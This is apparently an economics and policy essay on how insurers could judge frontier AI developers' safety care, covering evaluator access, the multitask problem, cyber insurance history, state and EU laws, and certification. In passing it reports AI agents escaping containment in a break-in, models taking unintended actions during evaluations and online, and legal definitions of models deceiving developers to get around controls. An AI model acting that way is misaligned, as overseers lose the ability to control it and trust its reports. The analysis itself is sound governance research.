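Insurers also need to compare developers, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If METR found few problems at Anthropic and Apollo found several at OpenAI, the difference might come from how much access the evaluators had rather than how careful the companies were.

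Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents running inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. An insurer could use an exercise like this to compare the four companies. But it covered only one month, so an insurer using it to price a yearly policy would have to assume that the developer would remain as careful for the other eleven.

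### Holding a model back

At the end of November, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. A delay can be strong evidence of care, because a developer is unlikely to let its rivals catch up just for a slightly lower premium. The news was somewhat surprising because Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

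But a delay is evidence of care only if the insurer knows the reason for it. A developer may also wait because it has too few chips, because the model performs badly, or because it wants to see what a rival releases. Sometimes a government makes the decision. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a restriction reduces a model's use, but it is little evidence of how careful the developer is.

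An insurer could ask for a release plan at the start of the policy and a signed explanation of every change to it, then check each explanation against test results and internal messages from the time. These checks would work best when a failed test led directly to a delay. If a delay had several causes, even the managers involved might disagree about whether safety was the decisive one.

Counting launch delays could also mislead an insurer. A developer that looks for problems throughout training may fix them without moving the launch date, while one that leaves testing until the last week may have to postpone several launches and would then look more cautious, even though it tested less carefully.

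Cancelled releases are even harder to count because outsiders may never learn that the model existed. When METR studied Anthropic's research, it learned when models became available to most of the company's employees, including a model that Anthropic never released. Seikouri points out that someone watching only public launches would miss a model already in use inside the company.

Withholding a model from the public does not stop it from causing harm, so an insurer cannot judge a developer's restraint by its release record alone. The developer may still let thousands of copies run inside the company with internet access. A contract would also need to cover internal use, limit what the model can access, and require logs of where it runs.

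### Problems that only the developer can report

Some failures become public only because the company chooses to reveal them. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed a good deal it didn't have to in its August 2026 risk report, some of it alarming. Assuming the company had not left out the worst, he found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit them all.

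Two more disclosures followed in October. Google said that, while training a model, it had misapplied a penalty signal meant to discourage unwanted behaviour. Anthropic said its models had taken unintended actions during evaluations. An insurer could have read both companies' system cards without suspecting either problem.

One of the actions in Anthropic's report came to light two months late. Until the company noticed it, an insurer with access to everything its staff knew wouldn't have known about it either. An insurer's knowledge therefore depends on how well the developer monitors its own models. Better monitoring is a form of care, but it also finds more incidents, so it may make a developer appear less safe than before.

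Suppose two developers each have ten serious lapses in a year, and one reports eight of them while the other reports two. An insurer that counted only reported lapses would charge the more open developer a higher premium. To avoid this, it would need a way to find unreported lapses, or at least to check how hard each developer had looked for them.

### Could insurers get the same access?

Some insurers already examine how their customers use AI. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before offering cover, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself. A mortgage tool does one job, and an insurer can eventually compare its decisions with which borrowers repaid. Frontier models are harder to check this way because they do thousands of jobs and the accidents that worry insurers most have not happened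 yet.

Embedded evaluation doesn't automatically give insurers better information. Under the terms Transluce describes, the board's safety committee receives the full report and the public receives a version that OpenAI may have redacted. Transluce doesn't mention a copy for insurers. An insurer that wanted the full report would have to negotiate for it.

Developers would have reasons to withhold information from an insurer. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. An insurer that covered several developers would hold such information about all of them. Lawyers for an injured person might also try to obtain the insurer's files.

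An insurer could choose and pay an evaluator to read the evidence at the developer's offices. The evaluator would answer a fixed set of questions: whether the developer ran every test in the contract on the version it released, whether it fixed the failures or recorded why it hadn't, and whether anyone overruled the testers. The insurer would get the answers without holding the evidence or seeing the trade secrets in it, and the developer would no longer be paying for its own assessment.

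OpenAI already accepts parts of this arrangement, since Transluce's staff will work on site, use OpenAI's devices, and examine documents that the public can't see. The main difference is that the evaluator would report to an insurer with money at stake.

Such an evaluator could probably tell from the developer's logs whether a test was run on the released version, but not whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model misbehave.

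## What happens when insurers reward only what they can check?

An insurer that can confirm that a test took place, but not how hard the testers tried, could still lower the premium slightly for each test the developer runs. Whether this makes the developer safer depends on what the testers would otherwise have done with their time.

Economists call this the multitask problem, after Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an agent who has several tasks and a principal who pays the agent but can measure only some of the work. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so teachers would have a reason to work harder but also to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Critics of such plans wanted schools to pay a fixed salary instead, and Holmström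 and Milgrom show that the critics could be right.

The result depends on the tasks being substitutes, meaning that they compete for the same time, attention or money, so doing more of one makes the other harder. If doing one task makes the other easier, the tasks are complements, and rewarding the measurable one increases both.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a likely example of the problem. BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. The company could easily measure successful exploration, but not how strictly crews followed the safety rules. People under pressure for results are tempted to put off repairing a backup system because the delay may seem to carry almost no risk.

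### A discount for tests but not for searching

Suppose a developer's safety staff do two kinds of work before a release. They run a documented test suite, a fixed list of tests with recorded results, which an insurer can check. They also search for failures that nobody has thought of yet, by trying unusual things and following up anything odd. This leaves little for an insurer to count. An extra hour on the suite prevents $100 of expected harm, and an extra hour of searching prevents $300. The developer has full cover, so it does both only for other reasons, such as its reputation and its staff's own concern about safety. (These figures are illustrative.)

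Let *v* be the harm that an extra hour of tests prevents, *w* the harm that an extra hour of searching prevents, and *d* the hours of searching lost for each extra hour of tests. If the insurer can measure the hours of tests exactly, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes

discount per hour of tests = *v* − *dw*.

If the tests take no time away from searching, the insurer should offer the full $100 discount. If each extra hour of tests takes 15 minutes away from searching, the best discount is $100 minus a quarter of $300, or $25. At 20 minutes, the best discount is zero. Beyond 20 minutes, the formula gives a negative number, so the insurer should charge the developer for running tests. But the developer could avoid the charge by running fewer tests, so in practice the insurer should offer no discount.

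To compare a weak discount with a strong one, suppose each dollar of discount per hour of testing leads the developer to add 100 hours of tests. The developer adds hours until the next one would cost more than the discount, so each added hour costs it half the discount on average. The table shows the expected harm prevented minus this cost. The discount itself cancels out because the developer gains what the insurer gives up.

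| Searching lost per extra hour of tests | Best discount per hour | Net gain from a $25 discount | Net gain from a $100 discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $219,000 | $500,000 |
| 15 minutes | $25 | $31,000 | −$250,000 |
| 30 minutes | $0 | −$156,000 | −$1,000,000 |

When each hour of tests takes 15 minutes away from searching, the $100 discount still makes accidents less likely, but the extra work costs twice as much as the harm it prevents. At 30 minutes, the discount makes accidents more likely. The developer runs 10,000 more hours of tests, which prevent $1 million of expected harm, but gives up 5,000 hours of searching that would have prevented $1.5 million.

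Holmström and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for a builder who divides a fixed amount of attention between finishing on time and working carefully. The homeowner can measure only punctuality. If the homeowner offers any bonus for it, the builder puts all his attention into finishing on time, so the best contract is a flat fee.

Their proof assumes that the builder does some careful work without a bonus, and the same assumption matters for insurance. If a fully insured developer wouldn't search for unknown failures anyway, rewarding tests can't reduce that search, and the insurer should offer the full $100. A badly designed discount therefore does the most damage at a developer that was already taking a lot of unobservable care.

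Under partial cover, the developer pays part of the loss from an accident, and this retained loss is the same whether a test or a search would have prevented the accident. That gives the developer a reason to do both, without favouring tests, and the insurer doesn't have to measure either.

### Why a poor measure can still be useful

An earlier result seems to recommend the opposite. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that any signal carrying extra information about a risk-averse agent's effort can improve the contract, however noisy the signal is. Let *e* be the agent's effort, *x* the outcome and *y* the signal. The signal is useless only if

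*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) *h*(*y* | *x*).

The left-hand side is the joint probability of the outcome and the signal, given the agent's effort. The equation holds if effort affects the outcome but a principal who knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from the signal.

Holmström uses burglary insurance as an example. A good lock makes a break-in less likely but doesn't change how much a burglar takes, so the size of the loss adds no evidence about the owner's precautions beyond the break-in itself. The best policy therefore charges the owner a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest, however large. Information about luck, rather than effort, can also be useful. In the 1979 paper, a machine's owner pays a repairman according to how long the machine runs, and does better by also finding out whether the repairman looked after the part that failed. An AI insurer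 could similarly ask whether an incident began in the developer's own system or in a customer's.

By this reasoning, a record of the test suite should be useful to the insurer. The two results are compatible because the 1979 model has only one kind of effort, so rewarding it cannot draw effort away from other tasks. When there are several tasks, the record is still informative, but a discount that grows with the number of tests may be the wrong way to use it. Holmström warns that an informative signal may not help if the contract has to take a simple form, such as a payment proportional to the signal.

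An insurer could instead make a basic test suite a condition of cover and give no discount for going further. The developer would then give up searching time only for the basic suite, which probably catches the most obvious failures. The insurer could also send an expert to look more closely when the record shows that a test is missing or has failed. Holmström points out that checking at random can also save money.

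The 1979 result also assumes that information is free and doesn't measure its value. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) notes that anyone deciding whether to pay for a more precise signal has to compare its benefit with its cost. An expert's visit may be worth paying for on a large policy but not on a small one.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have spent two decades covering a risk whose prevention is hard to observe. Their business grew after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to notify people whose data had been stolen. Victims sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In October 2012, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. The government hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts to customers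 who adopted them.

Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires about whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software and used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts without it. Insurers then set most premiums by revenue and industry, so better security lowered a customer's premium little or not at all.

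Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that many insurers kept assessing customers by questionnaire because they feared that anything more intrusive would drive those customers to competitors.

In this early failure, insurers barely rewarded security at all, whereas in the worked example they reward visible measures so strongly that customers neglect the rest.

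Insurers also made it harder to learn from breaches. They often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which defences were in place, because victims could use the record in court. So even insurers' own claims data may not show which precautions failed. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, agrees that this is a serious problem. He adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, which lowers its liability but leaves it more exposed to the next attack. His earlier paper cites a similar finding about insurance against employees' claims, where insurers mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

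In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. More recently, they have agreed on some controls that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. According to Trout, they now also scan customers' systems continuously, with help from technology start-ups and the big cloud companies, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire.

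Cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. Insurers aim to pay out about 40 to 60 percent of premiums in claims, a share called the loss ratio. Trout reports that the ratio was only 32.4 percent in 2017, although the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level.

But a healthy loss ratio is weak evidence that customers became safer. An insurer can restore it by tripling premiums or excluding the worst attacks, even if just as many customers suffer breaches. Trout himself says the industry's overall results show little about how well insurers price each customer's risk.

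### Whether AI insurers would repeat it

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same problems, often more severely. Companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and victims may not know that a model was involved. Most insurers don't employ people who can judge an AI system. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so insurers may require the wrong ones. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect premiums to depend on a company's size and industry again, and warn that insurers may demand "symbolic safeguards" that help in court without making a system safer. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may become common enough for insurers to study.

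Some of their evidence could support the other side. They cite an IBM survey in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls on their AI systems. If companies without breaches usually have such controls, an insurer could prevent a lot of harm with one simple requirement.

In his reply, Trout argues that critics overstate the problem of missing claims data, because every new risk starts without any. Insurers can also cheaply red-team an AI system, attacking it to see how it fails, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor.

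Insurers priced reactor accidents well. According to Trout's earlier paper, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years, and the later accident record was closer to the insurers' estimate. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, inspects each plant and can add a surcharge. Its ratings correlate with the safety regulator's reports, so it seems to distinguish between plants as well as price the average one.

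Trout argues, as a fallback, that pricing only needs to be right in aggregate, because premiums based on size and scale can still discourage excessive deployment. In the worked example, such a premium would reward neither task, so it would not draw anyone away from searching.

Better data could settle several disagreements, including whether the security controls that insurers required reduced breaches and whether an AI system's red-teaming results predict the losses it later causes. To test the first, researchers could compare companies that adopted multi-factor authentication because an insurer insisted with similar companies that didn't adopt it.

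They also disagree about what caused the ransomware losses. Schwarcz and Wolff blame insurers' poor understanding of the risk, while Trout blames the pandemic, which pushed companies into remote work before they had secured it. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge from 2019, before the pandemic. If that date is right, Trout's explanation can account only for the later losses.

The comparison with cyber insurance may be too pessimistic about whether insurers would pay for serious assessments. Cyber insurers sell many small policies, for which a long inspection isn't worth the cost. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention. There are only a few frontier developers, and each would want at least that much cover. More attention would help, but only with safety effort that an expert can observe.

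Researchers can't determine from data what should count as success for insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff ask whether it would lead companies to protect their systems better. Trout would also consider insurance successful if developers deployed less and caused less harm overall, even if none of them tested more carefully.

### Which safety work would gain and which would lose

Industry figures are already advising some companies that use AI on how to look safe to an insurer. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, reports that they tell companies to keep audit trails and an up-to-date list of their AI systems, leave high-impact decisions to people, and have outsiders test their models for bias. She hopes fear of losing cover will achieve what years of similar advice from research institutes did not.

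At a frontier developer, insurers' rewards are most likely to increase similar kinds of work: named tests, written approvals, incident plans, limits on who can use a model, and defences against known attacks. Trout suggests that insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. These precautions are useful, and a developer that lacks them is probably careless in other ways too.

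The most obvious effect would be less open-ended searching, but a developer might also neglect work that makes its visible record look worse. A harder version of a named test lowers the model's score, and better monitoring finds more incidents. A researcher who writes down a doubt about a launch creates evidence that a lawyer could later use, as investigators do when they write up a data breach.

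Developers might share less safety research if insurers ranked them against one another. Holmström notes that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation. A developer that gave its rivals a good safety method would help raise their ranking and lower its own.

A strong reward can also corrupt the measure it is based on. Holmström describes how American schools came under pressure to raise test scores, and investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools in Atlanta. A developer could raise its score without falsifying anything, by training a model on material resembling the insurer's tests. This wouldn't make the model safer in situations the tests didn't cover.

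### Whether tests and searching compete in practice

Producing results for an insurer and searching for unknown problems probably compete in the weeks before a launch. The same few people know the new model well enough to do either, both need computing power, and the release date limits how much of each the staff can finish. A discount that depended on having many results at launch would take time from searching when there is the least to spare.

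Over a longer period, searching for new kinds of failure and running a suite of tests can help each other. When searchers find a new kind of failure, they can turn it into a test and run it on every later model, and the software that runs the suite makes it quicker to try new attacks. Rerunning an automated test takes computing time but very little staff time, whereas writing a report on it for an insurer may take a skilled researcher several days. An insurer would therefore displace less searching by rewarding automated tests than by rewarding paperwork.

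Holmström and Milgrom also suggest reducing the conflict by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could have separate teams for tests and for searching, so no researcher would have to choose between them. But the insurer's customer is the whole company, and its managers could still move money and people from one team to the other. To prevent this, the policy could set a minimum number of staff and computing hours for searching, which an auditor could check. In the worked example, a binding minimum would stop tests from taking hours away from searching, and the insurer could then offer the full $100 discount. However, the developer could still assign its best researchers to the tests.

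## Can legal compliance or certification stand in for care?

An insurer could make cover depend on meeting an existing legal duty or private standard instead of writing its own list of tests. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all set safety duties for frontier developers, and private bodies certify companies against their own standards.

### Why compliance suits a contract

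A clause requiring the developer to comply with a named law is fairly easy to enforce, because neither side wrote the law and complying with it produces dated records.

A developer also has to make statements when it applies for insurance, and the insurer can usually cancel the policy if the developer misstated something important. In 2022 Travelers, a large American insurer, asked a court to void a cyber policy for this reason. Its customer, International Control Services, had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the customer protected only its firewall this way. The customer agreed to give up the policy. Travelers only had to show that a specific statement was false, not that its customer was careless in general.

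The Hugging Face break-in has led to a dispute about vaguer statements. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet in the preceding weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. An insurer that had relied on a promise of "strict control" would now face a long argument about what those words meant. A promise that a named person would review the agents' network traffic every day would be much easier to check.

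### What the state laws require

A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan, to follow the plan, or to reach a certain level of safety. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to publish a plan and follow it, but let them choose the level of safety.

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious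 crime without human oversight, or escapes control. With each new model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved in them.

New York nearly went further with a bill, passed by its legislature in 2025, that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. That version replaced the earlier text and contains no such ban.

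A developer can therefore comply fully with a weak plan. Suppose one developer's framework promises to run a named test before every release and to hold back any model that fails, while another's promises to "consider appropriate evaluations". The second promise is much harder to break, so if developers lost their insurance for a breach, both would have a reason to write the vaguer version. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits this a little by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California asks only how they approach it. Developers may also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An insurer would do better to attach the current framework to the policy and require the developer to get its consent before weakening the framework.

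The states' penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An insurance policy could make a breach more expensive. If OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover depended on its following its framework, and it had a 1 percent chance each year of a claim that large, a breach would cost it an average of $3 million a year in lost cover, three times California's maximum penalty per violation.

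### What an insurer could learn from them, and when

| Regime | Publish a plan? | Follow it? | Reach a set level of safety? | Outside audit | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | None required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in detail | Yes | No | None required | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No | Yearly | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |
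| EU AI Act and code of practice | Under the code, a summary if needed | Under the code, yes | A general duty to reduce risk, with no fixed level | Under the code, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |

Frameworks and release reports are public, so every insurer can read them. Incident reports would be more useful for pricing, but the states keep them confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

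The laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. It must involve a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, a theft or alteration of the model that injures someone, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception. An insurer trying to learn from near misses could therefore go years without receiving a report.

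Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless prefer SB 53's emphasis on reporting to heavier liability. They argue that if governments had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers would now know much more about which defences work. That is a good reason to collect reports, but the present definitions would have to cover smaller incidents before insurers could learn as much about AI from them. In the meantime, an insurance policy could require the developer to send its insurer a copy of every official report, and to report smaller incidents as well.

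Two less prominent duties may help insurers more. Developers must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover models that public release reports miss, and although they are confidential, an insurer could ask for them. When developers redact anything, they must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an insurer investigating an accident would have some chance of finding out what the developer knew beforehand.

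Employees are another possible source. California and Illinois have laws protecting safety staff who report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These laws don't list insurers, so a researcher who went to the insurer instead might have no protection under them.

The laws also leave a gap because they define a frontier model by the computing used to train it. A developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing could take that model outside its legal framework. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from 2027. An insurer could avoid the problem by covering and setting conditions for every model the developer runs.

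Congress might also override the state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft House bill would have suspended state AI laws for three years. If such a bill passed, an insurance policy that required only "compliance with SB 53" might require nothing, so an insurer would be safer copying the duties it cares about into the contract.

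### Illinois's yearly audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check compliance. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and why. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An insurer would find that assessment useful because it comes closer than most paperwork to showing whether anyone can stop a launch.

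The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions. It may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The law gives insurers no right to the unredacted report, though a policy could require the developer to share it.

The audit checks whether a developer complied with the law, which requires it to follow its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without judging whether those tests would detect a dangerous model. A yearly audit may also cover models that the company has since replaced.

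It isn't clear who will audit AI developers. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the Illinois law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but have little experience with frontier models, while AI evaluation groups know the models but have little experience with that kind of checking. Malackowski and Malackowski founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from a new profession, but Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified auditors in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Malackowski and Malackowski add that many evaluation groups have research ties to developers, which they think the law forbids. The law's ban is on financial interests, however, so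 a group that takes no money from the developer might still qualify.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a level of safety. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has this risk. Developers of these models must test them (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

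A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that signs must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead, but it proposes the criteria itself. It must also send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The public may see only a summary, so an insurer would again have to get the full report from the developer.

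The fines are far larger than the American ones. The Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to the greater of €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, so a company with $20 billion of revenue could owe $600 million. Where the law doesn't let companies insure against such fines, a developer would still have a reason to comply even if insurance covered all of its other liability. Uninsurable punitive damages would have the same effect. An insurer that can't observe care would benefit from this without doing anything.

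### Private certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no score that a model must reach. Companies that use or develop AI can be certified. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The applicant chooses and pays the certification body, which returns each year to check that the management system is still running.

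A certificate of good management mainly shows an insurer that somebody is responsible for AI risk and keeps records, but not how well they do the job. In 2026 Anthropic took two months to notice that one of its models had acted in unintended ways on the internet, and such a certificate would not have revealed the delay.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, includes more testing. It has requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It requires an audit of the company's controls, and it also requires outsiders to test the agent by attacking it at least every three months. The insurer can therefore learn something about how the agent behaves as well as about the company's controls.

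But AIUC-1 mainly reaches companies that build agents on top of frontier models and sell them to other businesses. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that large customers want their suppliers insured, and suppliers adopt the safeguards that insurers require. They acknowledge that good risk models for frontier systems are still missing. (Dattani and Kvist founded the company behind AIUC-1, and Dattani also sits on METR's board.) A test of a customer-service agent may show whether it leaks private data, but not how the developer of the underlying model contains its experiments.

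No public study appears to compare losses at AI companies with and without either certificate. The closest evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies five basic defences, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. The government says organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference must arise because careful companies are more likely to apply and would have fewer breaches anyway. An insurer can use a certificate to sort customers by risk even if certification prevents nothing, but it cannot conclude that requiring one would make a careless customer safer.

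Cyber Essentials also certifies particular defences against common attacks, so it is more like Michigan's double-walled fuel tanks than like ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for frontier developers would be most useful if it covered equally specific precautions, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet. Even then, the developer might move effort from uncertified work to certified work, which is the multitask problem.

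### How compliance counts in court

Breaking a safety law usually counts against a defendant. In California, it can create a presumption of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. In Illinois, it is evidence of negligence that a jury may weigh. Compliance helps the defendant much less. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) notes that a developer can argue that following recommended practices shows reasonable care, but courts generally treat legal requirements as a minimum and may find that a careful company would have done more.

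The three state AI laws leave this arrangement in place and add to the duties developers already have under other laws. The New York and Illinois laws create no right for injured people to sue over a violation, so a victim would still need an ordinary claim such as negligence, in which the violation might serve as evidence. The violation would also have to be connected to the harm. Skipping a containment check that the framework promised might cause a break-in, but publishing a report late would not. The $1 million cap in SB 53 limits what the state can collect for a violation, not what victims can recover.

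The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will make European law more favourable to victims. Courts will presume that a product, including software, is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question.

For an insurer, then, compliance can be valuable even if it prevents no accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that does $200 million of harm, and a court would find it negligent half the time. The insurer's expected claims are

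*p* × *q* × *L* = 1% × 50% × $200 million = $1 million,

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that a court holds the developer liable for it, and *L* the damages. If better paperwork cuts *q* to 40 percent, the insurer saves $200,000 a year and the number of accidents stays the same. If a real safeguard instead cuts *p* to 0.9 percent, it prevents $200,000 of expected harm, but the insurer saves only $100,000, because it would have paid for only half of that harm. The insurer would give the paperwork twice the discount. (The figures are illustrative.)

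This could produce the "symbolic safeguards" that Schwarcz and Wolff fear, even if every insurer priced correctly. The problem would be much smaller under strict liability, because the developer would owe damages however good its records were. Insurers would then discount premiums for paperwork only if it made accidents less likely or less severe. Compliance is thus a better stand-in for care under strict liability than under negligence, where courts' uncertainty about the standard of care makes favourable documents especially valuable.

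A safe harbour, which shields compliant developers from liability, would push *q* towards zero. Weil and Arnold oppose safe harbours because a shielded developer would have little reason to take precautions the law didn't name. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help, since insurers have no reason to price harms they never have to pay for.

### Should developers choose their own referees?

Some reformers want private organisations to do more than audit compliance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes proposals in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify that developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, developed the idea as "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private experts understand AI better than legislators do and can update technical standards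 faster. The attraction for insurers is that a verifier would judge the outcome, not just whether the developer followed its own plan.

Several governments are considering versions of this. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from tort claims, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the act could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

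Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Strict verifiers would lose business to lenient ones, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop for high ratings on their securities. The government could revoke lenient verifiers' licences, but it would be using private verifiers because it lacks the technical expertise needed to identify the lenient ones. Illinois's audit has a milder form of the same problem. The developer is not allowed to tie the auditor's fee to the result, but it still decides whom to hire the following year.

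Good experimental evidence suggests that changing who picks and pays auditors can improve both the audits and the behaviour of the companies audited. In Gujarat, India, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. However, the experiment changed several things at once, and a smoke measurement is easier to repeat than a judgement about how hard researchers searched for dangers.

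Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and charges their manufacturers. Weil replies that Underwriters Laboratories earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers can pay for its tests now because people who buy a toaster are also the ones it might burn, so they want the mark to be reliable. A company that buys an AI agent has less reason to care whether the agent hacks a stranger.

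Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify their safety. Insurers could hire the same experts as a licensed verifier, but would have to pay if those experts were wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge a model's safety itself. Illinois tries to keep auditors honest by forbidding any financial interest in the developer, whereas Weil wants the verifier to have a large financial interest, as long as it loses money when the developer causes harm.

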